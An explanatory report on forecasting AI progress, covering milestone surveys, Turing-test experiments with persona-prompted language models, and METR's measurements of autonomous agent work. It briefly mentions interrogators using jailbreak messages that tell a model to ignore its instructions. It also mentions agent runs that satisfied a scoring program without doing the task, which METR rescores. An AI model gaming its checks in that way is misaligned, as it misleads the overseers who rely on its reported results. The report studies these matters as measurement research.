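*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, has the best detail on a physical task alongside several language tasks. Respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was an even chance that AI could do each task. The median was 5 years for folding laundry, 7 for transcribing speech, 10 for translation at human level, 25 for writing a history essay and 30 for providing telephone banking. Only two to nine people answered each question, so these are the opinions of a few individuals. Still, the longest of the three estimates for laundry was 10 years, while the four estimates for the essay ranged from 5 to 50.

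| Milestone | Who gave the date | Forecast | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test | AGI researchers, 2009 | 2040 | Reached in short tests |
| Translate languages | Survey of 2016 | 2024 | Reached for widely spoken languages |
| Write a high-school essay | Survey of 2016 | 2026 | Reached |
| Drive a truck | Survey of 2016 | 2027 | Driverless vehicles work in limited areas only |
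| Work in retail | Survey of 2016 | 2031 | Not reached |
| Write a bestselling book | Survey of 2016 | 2049 | No clear case |
| Work as a surgeon | Survey of 2016 | 2053 | Not reached |
| Fold laundry | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 5 years' wait | Demonstrated, but not as a routine human-level skill |
| Transcribe speech | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 7 years' wait | Reached in ordinary conditions |
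| Provide telephone banking | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 30 years' wait | In dispute |
| Wire a new house | Survey of 2023 | 2040 | Not reached |

The last column is a set of judgements, and the survey's definition of feasibility makes them harder. In the 2023 wave, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task could be feasible before anyone had done it. The table counts a task as reached if machines do it about as well as a competent person under ordinary conditions.

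One way to score a forecast order is to take every pair of milestones and check whether the one with the earlier forecast came first. The six dates from 2016 make fifteen pairs. Machines have reached two of the six milestones (translation and essays), so eight pairs can be scored, and the respondents had all eight in the right order. The other seven can't be scored, because machines have reached neither milestone in six of them and it is unclear whether translation or essays came first.

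This result doesn't depend much on the doubtful verdicts. If a machine has already written a bestseller, some time after machines learned to write school essays, then eleven pairs are settled and respondents ordered nine of them correctly. Their two mistakes were expecting truck driving and retail work before the bestseller.

The forecasts for the five tasks in *Forecasting AI Progress* did worse. Six of the ten pairs of tasks have a known order if machines can match people at transcribing, translating and writing a history essay, but not yet at folding laundry or telephone banking. Respondents ordered three of the six correctly. The three mistakes all involve laundry, which they expected first. If telephone banking has also been reached, they were wrong to expect laundry before it too, and got three of seven pairs right. If a successful demonstration were enough to count a task as reached,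 the laundry results would depend on which robot video one accepted and how tidy the pile of clothes was.

The two lists together give eleven correct pairs out of fourteen, but the pairs overlap, so the total is less precise than it looks. All three errors come from one misjudged task, and all eight successes on the 2016 list involve the translation or essay milestone.

A more serious problem is that the 2016 list mixes two types of question. Essays, translation and the bestseller were tasks, but driving a truck, working in retail and surgery were occupations, which respondents dated in a separate set of questions. People seem to give later dates for whole occupations (see the last column of the first table). Six of the eight correct pairs compare a language task with an occupation, and the other two compare language tasks with each other, so the format may explain part of the respondents'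 success. When the same type of question covered both language and physical skill, as with laundry against transcription, translation and essays, the forecasters got the order wrong every time.

Machine-learning researchers expected machines to do several practical language tasks within about a decade, and they were roughly right. They did not generally expect language to come last. But they wrongly treated folding laundry as nearly solved. Laundry seems simple because people fold it without effort, while a surgeon's job brings to mind years of training. The forecasters seem to have made the error behind Moravec's paradox, assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, although the evidence here is one task and very few people.

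### How much depends on the question

The survey researchers have found that wording can move a forecast date by decades. For every timing question, half the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the 2023 wave, and give the probability for each. The two versions are logically equivalent, but fixed years produce later forecasts. In 2023 the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The published date gives the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

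The choice between the two question wordings affects dates more than order, since both wordings apply to all the tasks and each participant sees only one. The difference between tasks and occupations can reverse an order. The survey's two main questions, one about every task and the other about every occupation, seem to describe nearly the same event, yet the answers in 2023 were about seventy years apart. Portfolio reports that the gap was 56 years in the December 2024 wave and that the researchers still did not know why it was so large.

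Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for why respondents to the 2023 survey gave later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task. The questions about every occupation come after questions about particular jobs, and thinking through examples may make people more cautious. Some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Another possibility is that respondents include physical manipulation when they picture an occupation but leave it out when they picture a task. If so, the headline date is in large part a forecast about desk work, and researchers have been giving a separate, much later forecast for robots. Nobody has tested this, and it is weakened by the fact that respondents expected mathematics and computing occupations to be automated last.

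The reported date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose half the respondents are certain that a task will take 5 years and the other half are certain it will take 50. The average curve reaches 50% after 5 years and stays there until year 50, so any date in between would fit the answers equally well. Real answers are less extreme, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

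Forecast dates for the general question also moved far more than dates for single tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task came forward by 13 years. Dates for the 32 single tasks that appeared in both waves came forward by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Convincing chatbots had reached the public between the two waves. Respondents may have taken the chatbots' ability to talk about anything as evidence of general ability without thinking that it brought laundry or wiring much closer. The surveys can't confirm this, because respondents didn't have to explain their answers.

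The survey is also limited by who replied. In the December 2024 wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The researchers think the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. Roboticists are the missing group for physical skill. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, found little difference between roboticists and other AI experts on the general question, with median dates of 2065 and 2061 respectively. Roboticists might still have been less hopeful about laundry, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that expert groups might differ on other topics.

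### Ratings of jobs

Economists and computer scientists have also tried to work out which jobs machines could do by examining the tasks involved. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known attempt, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. They named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which includes negotiating, persuading and caring for other people.

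This list resembles Moravec's 1998 landscape in classing dealing with people and handling objects as hard for machines. Frey and Osborne concluded that low-paid jobs that required little education were most at risk of automation, since they seemed to involve the least creative and social work.

Ten years later, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about pay. They rated the tasks in American occupations by whether a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time a worker needs without loss of quality. Higher-paid jobs were rated more exposed because they involve more reading, writing and programming. Jobs that depend on manual work were the least exposed.

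The two studies contradict each other less than this suggests. Frey and Osborne forecast automation by any computer-controlled machine, including robots, while Eloundou and colleagues left robots out, so a roofer was bound to score low. Exposure also means that a worker could save time, not that a machine could do the job alone. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to check it and take responsibility for it.

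Perception and manipulation has held up best of Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks. Writing and programming now look much more open to machines than a reader of the 2013 study would have guessed. Social intelligence is harder to judge, because a machine that is pleasant and persuasive in text has part of what they meant, but it cannot calm a frightened patient while changing a dressing. Neither study gave dates for individual abilities, so neither can confirm an order of arrival by itself. They do show that in 2013 it was still respectable to assume that dealing with people is about as hard as dealing with objects, the assumption behind a late date for conversation.

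### A composite question on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms, unlike surveys, let people revise their answers at any time and score them once the outcome is known. One of the most quoted questions on Metaculus, one such platform, is when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize silver medal, do well on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, get a good score on the mathematics part of the SAT (the American university entrance exam), and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

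The question requires one system to do every task in the bundle, which keeps out specialized programs. Programmers had often met a single milestone by writing a program that could do nothing else, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess. A program written only to chat would fail the exam and the game. This requirement is sensible if the aim is to date the arrival of general ability, but it makes the question a poor source for dating the arrival of humanlike conversation.

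The question resolves only when a system meets the last and hardest condition. A forecaster who is certain that machines can already converse should still answer 2028 if they expect the video game to take until then. Another may give the same date because they think the game is easy but a serious Turing test is two years off. The community's median moves when new models appear, but the movement alone can't show which condition people have changed their minds about. The Turing test condition is also awkward to judge because the Loebner Prize has ended and no jury now exists to award the medal.

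None of the four conditions requires physical manipulation. Metaculus has a companion question about the first "general" AI system, which requires a longer Turing test with hostile questioning and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Its conditions are harder throughout, so it must come later, but the gap between the two medians combines the difficulty of the longer conversation with that of the assembly task. Separate questions with the same wording and success rate, one on a two-hour conversation and one on the model car, would have directly measured which forecasters expected first.

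## Controlled Turing tests of language models

In January 2025, Temtsin and colleagues published a three-party test in which interrogators picked out the machine in 36 of 37 games. In the San Diego experiments, which began weeks later, interrogators chose one model over a real person in 73% of games, according to *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). That model was newer, but its instructions and the interrogators were also different.

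### Tests of older models

The first tests of language models mostly used the two-party form. Wellyanto and colleagues describe one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a persona. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of the games against a machine.

In October 2023, Jones and Bergen ran a smaller online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of its games, while real people did so in 66%. The model's instructions greatly affected its pass rate. Temtsin and colleagues report that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules for matching and replacing keywords, did better than all four versions of GPT-3.5 and three of the eight versions of GPT-4.

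Jones, Bergen and two colleagues followed this with *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The title's claim is based on comparing GPT-4's 54% with the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4 scored thirteen points below the real people. A newer model, GPT-4o, reached 77% with a persona prompt.

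The three-party form was harder for machines. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and Jones and Bergen cite another three-party test of an older model. Interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time in both. Temtsin and colleagues suspected that short time limits had helped machines in earlier studies. Their own games had no time limit and lasted about 14 minutes on average, but a game's length did not predict whether the interrogator identified the machine.

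The instructions may have mattered more than the time. GPT-4-Turbo had to answer in formal language, seldom ask questions, and use one sentence to deny being a robot. Its persona was a student at the interrogators' own university, so they could compare its answers with what they knew.

The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman. Interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. Under these conditions, Turing's criterion and the 50% mark are almost the same standard.

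### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, the hidden person who competes with the machine. The interrogator exchanged typed messages of up to 300 characters with both witnesses at once. The machine replied after a short delay based on the length of its message, since an instant answer would have revealed that it was a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator picked the witness they thought was human and gave a reason.

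The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Even the minimal prompt included a notice that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also included the game's instructions and news from after the model's training. The persona prompt added an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and the two main models after an exploratory trial of five prompts and seven models, so the experiment tested the best combinations they had found.

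They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The table gives the win rates, including those from a later test with a fifteen-minute limit.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | | 59% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
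| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. Under this rule, careless interrogators or too few games could also produce a pass. The study included ELIZA to check for carelessness, and interrogators in both groups identified it far more often than chance. The number of games is more of a concern for LLaMA, which won 49 of 108 games against students. That result is compatible with a true win rate between about 36% and 55%. This concern does not apply to GPT-4.5 with a persona, which had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups.

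Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that a pass still counts if the model depended on a prompt, because every program needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model permanently. But they concede that the models could not work out for themselves which behaviour would look human, even when told the purpose of the game.

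The fifteen-minute test addresses the complaint that five minutes is too short. Its 205 participants, recruited through Prolific, could not end a game early. They played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5 and kept the persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59%), only just significantly above 50% after correction for multiple tests.

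LLaMA is the only model that was given a persona in both tests. Among online participants, its win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute test to 56% in the fifteen-minute test, but with only about 140 or 150 games in each, the drop could be due to chance. Within the fifteen-minute test, interrogators did no better in games with more messages. They correctly identified the human in 41% of games against GPT-5 and 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, well below the 70% maximum that Turing predicted.

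### What interrogators asked

Turing imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. The most common approach was small talk about the witness's day or job (61%), followed by questions about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences (50%). Some interrogators asked whether the witness was human (19%) or tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the game's interface (13%). The percentages total more than 100 because a game could include several approaches.

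The most accurate interrogators said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few people tried either method. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods worked or whether more skilful interrogators happened to use them.

Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies for telling a model from a person. Jones and Bergen suggest that models, despite having no bodies, imitate such answers easily because people have written so much about these experiences.

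Some evidence points the other way. *Cultural Competence in Context*, in which Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen report the Finnish test, also describes an earlier game among rock climbers. The model used climbing slang fluently and got the facts right, but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers may have caught it because, unlike strangers making small talk, they knew in detail what such answers should contain.

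When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many wrote that they could just tell. Their verdicts were most accurate when they mentioned how directly a witness handled questions, or that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. To pass as human, a model therefore has to avoid showing most of what it knows.

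Undergraduates did better than online participants with nearly every strategy. They may have been helped by common ground with the human witnesses, since they could ask about campus lunch spots or current slang. Even so, they usually judged GPT-4.5 with a persona, rather than their fellow student, to be the human. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict accuracy in either group. The study did not recruit experts or give participants practice with feedback, so it doesn't establish how well a trained interrogator could do.

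### Finnish strangers and old friends

Segersven and Henttonen expected their machine to fail because models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They wanted to remove the researcher's influence on the persona, so they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

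Judges had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, so the machine passed. With so few games, the true identification ratio could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.35, and at the upper end judges would be right about two times in three. The test is better evidence that a 2026 model, given the rules of the game, could write a workable persona for itself, which the San Diego models had not managed unaided.

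The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on linguistic clues, such as the missing comma and colloquial word form that one judge cited. In the 58 exchanges where they did so, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones, with an identification ratio of −0.35. They did best when they asked about the known limits of language models (0.29), and slightly better than chance when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings (0.14).

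A harder test is to imitate one particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which an interrogator talks to someone they know and to an impersonator of that person. The players discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that nobody can just ask what they got for their last birthday. The researchers built a system that used ten years of one researcher's private messages, and they invited 20 of that researcher's friends and colleagues to play.

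In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators chose the system over a friend who was imitating the researcher. When the system competed against the real researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. Neither result differs significantly from chance, though with so few rounds only a very large effect would. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe another group's study, in which acquaintances of a person ranked possible replies by how likely that person was to have written them. Current methods of imitating a person failed with these acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Interrogators in most Turing tests are strangers, who have only a general idea of how a human writes.

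### Why training helps a model pass

Training a language model reduces the difference between its text and human text, and this can be related exactly to a Turing test, which measures whether a person can detect that difference.

Suppose a judge reads one transcript, which is equally likely to contain a person's replies or a machine's, and decides whether it is human. In the five-minute two-party test, interrogators called 67% of people's transcripts and 54% of GPT-4's human. A judge with these rates would be right about 67% of the people's transcripts and 46% of the machine's, for an average accuracy of 56.5%. This equals 50% plus half the gap between 67% and 54%.

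The total variation distance (TV) is the largest possible gap between the probability that a person's transcript falls in a given set and the probability that the machine's does. It runs from 0, when people and the machine are equally likely to write every possible text, to 1, when no text could come from both. The best possible judge is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. Leaving aside sampling error, the GPT-4 result implies a TV of at least 0.13 for those conversations, because interrogators achieved a gap that large.

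Training reduces a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). KL is the average, over texts that people write, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under human writing and its probability under the model. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Training on human text minimises the average of −log(the model's probability for the next token), which equals the unpredictability of human writing plus the KL per token. Training can't change how unpredictable people are, so any improvement on human text comes from a smaller KL.

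By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). The KL of a whole transcript is the sum of the contributions from each token. The interrogator's messages add nothing to it, because the interrogator would respond to the same text in the same way whoever wrote it.

If a model has an excess of 0.001 nats per token, it gives the token a person actually wrote a probability that is, on average, about 0.1% lower than the true one. Over 200 tokens the KL is 0.2, so TV is at most √0.1, or about 0.32, and no judge can be right more than about 66% of the time. Two hundred tokens is a reasonable length for a five-minute game, in which the witness typically sent about four messages of at most 300 characters.

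In a three-party game, the judge sees both texts and knows that exactly one is human. If the KL divergence between human and model text is about the same in both directions, this roughly doubles the divergence available to the judge and so raises the limit.

| Tokens from each witness | KL per transcript | Best judge, one transcript | Best judge, a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | at most 66% | at most 72% |
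| 800 | 0.8 | at most 82% | at most 95% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | no limit | no limit |

At 2,000 tokens, the inequality no longer rules out a perfect judge. The machine might still be hard to detect, but its small error per token would not guarantee that.

The same inequality applies to work done in text. If a model's output were within a TV of 0.3 of a skilled worker's, its success rate could be at most 30 percentage points lower. But a long job can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length the inequality no longer guarantees success even if the excess per token is tiny. Ordinary human writing is also the wrong target for finishing a job correctly, because it includes people's mistakes.

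This argument is a reason to expect convincing short conversation early, because small differences from human writing have little room to accumulate in a short text. It does not prove that current models are close enough to human text for the limit to apply. The figure of 0.001 is only an illustration. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human writing is, so we can't subtract that from a model's training score to find the true excess. Most training text is also material like web pages and books, and a model that predicts those well may be worse at predicting how a student answers a stranger.

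### The differences that people miss

Software has since detected many differences between the human and model witnesses in the San Diego transcripts. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify the conversation with a human witness in each of 557 pairs from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of language models, chose correctly in 89% of the pairs, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it was given single conversations, as expected from the argument about pairs.

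An accuracy of 77% means that TV was at least about 0.55 for this collection. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL was then at least 0.6 nats, three times the total in the 200-token example. The collection includes ELIZA and models without personas, so the figure describes a mixture rather than the best impersonator. But Hager and colleagues report that GPTZero did about equally well against models with and without the persona prompt, so the persona did not make the text statistically indistinguishable from human writing.

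The model did deceive judges who relied on the content and style of the conversation. Human interrogators were right in 69% of these games when the model had no persona and 40% when it had one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 96% without the persona and 59% with it. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus never missed it. Hager and colleagues also warn that the best judges were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models.

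Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two possible reasons for a pass more directly. Either the text contains no information about its source, or the judge fails to use the information it contains. They collected answers written by people and by GPT-4 or GPT-5 to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then saw pairs of answers, one human and one from a model, and had to pick out either the human one or the model's.

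The first analysis measured how much information the answers contained about their source. A simple statistical model, using a dozen features such as length, typos and punctuation, distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%.

People made much less use of the difference. Zhao and colleagues measured their sensitivity on a scale where 0 means guessing. When picking the human answer, people scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs. People noticed that GPT-4's answers were conspicuously long, but they mostly overlooked or underweighted the remaining signs in GPT-5's answers, such as denser punctuation. These were written answers to set questions, and a live interrogator can follow up a suspicion, but the San Diego transcripts suggest a similar pattern.

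### What chat tuning changes and a persona restores

GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games without a persona, even though the first stage of training makes a model's text resemble human text. The explanation is the second stage, when developers turn the model into a useful assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of answer that raters prefer. The objective at this stage is the raters' approval, and nothing keeps the text close to what people would have written.

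Raters tend to like complete, polite and tidy answers, whereas a person chatting to a stranger for course credit writes "idk lol". The tuned model also answers questions on any subject, keeps answering for as long as the conversation lasts, and is trained to acknowledge that it is an AI. These habits are helpful in an assistant but make its text less like a person's. The most informative signs of GPT-4 in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern, since its answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos.

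Tuning does not erase what the model learned from human writing. A persona prompt makes short, casual, misspelled messages likely again. This is why a paragraph of instructions could double GPT-4.5's win rate without further training.

However, a persona restores only one kind of human writing. The online participants in the five-minute games were 39 on average, and most would not have written like an introverted student who uses a lot of internet slang. A set of transcripts that all sounded like this student would be easy to tell from a set by real participants, even if each message could have come from a person. The prompt made GPT-4.5 convincing by making it write in a way that interrogators took to be human, which is not necessarily how the average person writes.

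### Why a machine can beat real people

The 73% win rate of GPT-4.5 with a persona is evidence that its text differed from the human witnesses' text, though the rate is sometimes taken as a stronger form of indistinguishability. If the two had been identical in distribution, every method of judging would have been right 50% of the time on average. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of games.

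Jones and Bergen explain the interrogators' mistake by saying that a Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's picture of a human, or how badly it fits their picture of an AI. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language made a similar mistake by assuming that a machine would write correctly.

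Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can still count as having passed if it beats real people, because people also differ in how human they seem to a stranger. A witness with a dry manner or slow typing would lose to a livelier one. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. They reject the idea that the models won by simple tricks alone, because each win required the machine to seem more human than a person in the same game. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a trick that exploits a false belief about machines works just as well in a direct comparison.

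People may correct these beliefs as they see more machine writing, and the win rates of particular prompts would then fall. There is little sign of this so far. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers when asked to find the AI, but not when asked to find the human. In all three San Diego studies, chatbot use made no consistent difference.

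## Measurements of long, unsupervised computer work

In early 2025, when GPT-4.5 was winning most of its five-minute Turing tests against real people, the best AI agents could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A year later, they could complete about half of those that take twelve hours. Both estimates come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do without help. METR's measurements are the best record of how quickly autonomous work has improved, but they mostly cover programming. Agents do much worse on office work and on the everyday jobs that AI companies give them.

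### How METR builds a time horizon

METR publishes its results and method on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. To measure how long a task takes a person, METR usually pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. The AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, and rescore them.

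Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% at t = h and 80% at t = h × 4^(−1/β), so when β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

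An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

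### From one hour to more than sixteen

| Model | Added to METR's tracker | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
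| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first four rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated older models in January on a larger set of 228 tasks. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, so the values in these rows may be slightly too high.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in roughly a year, doubling about every three and a half months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the true doubling time could be anywhere from two months to five. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed much too conservative by early March, though she doesn't take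 the twelve-hour figure literally.

The intervals widen because METR is running out of hard tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length where there are few or no results, and one or two more failures would move the crossing by many hours. When it reported its result for Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

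The measured speed of growth also depends on which tasks are in the suite. On the January suite, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older suite. The January suite's doubling time is 89 days when measured from 2024 and 196 days when measured from 2019. The change of suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

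The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the new suite, so part of the growth between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Growth since then has been in the range where difficulty rises steadily.

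METR has since tried to raise the upper limit of what its tests can measure. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

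This difference arises partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's original suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so it favours work that developers can most easily train models to do.

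### Desktop work, freelance projects and reliability

Yuan and colleagues' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its 108 tasks come from professional work, often involve several programs, and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed about a fifth of the tasks.

Two months later the scores were much the same. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model, Qwen-CUA-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, fully completed 21.2% of tasks and scored 53.3% with credit for correct intermediate results. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that a task counts as fully completed only if the agent's final score is 1, and that the partial-credit score is an average over all 108 tasks. An agent can therefore earn more than half of the credit and still leave about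 four in five tasks unfinished or wrong.

These results look poor beside a horizon of twelve hours or more. Some of the difference comes from comparing different models, since METR has not published a horizon for Qwen-CUA-Max. The work also differs, because a coding agent can run a test and read an error message, while an agent clicking through a spreadsheet may get no sign that it has copied a figure into the wrong column. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the failures in OSWorld 2.0 involve keeping track of constraints, carrying information between stages, noticing things the screen doesn't show, and checking the result.

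The tasks are not fully unsupervised either. Some require information or permission from the user, and a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions.

Freelance work is a harder test, because the client wants a finished product. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and people judged whether the agents' work was good enough to accept. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In October 2025, when the result was published, METR's longest time horizons were a few hours, and many of the projects had taken the freelancer more than a working day. The result is a year old, so it is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows how much agents' performance on a programming benchmark could differ from their performance on paid client work at the time.

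Another line of research treats reliability as separate from average success. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan introduced *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as an attempt to quantify "the capability-reliability gap". The paper measures, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it still works when conditions change slightly (robustness), and whether people can tell in advance when it will fail (predictability). Two agents that each solve 70% of tasks can differ on all of these. If one always fails on the same kinds of task, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does.

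### Agents at work in AI companies

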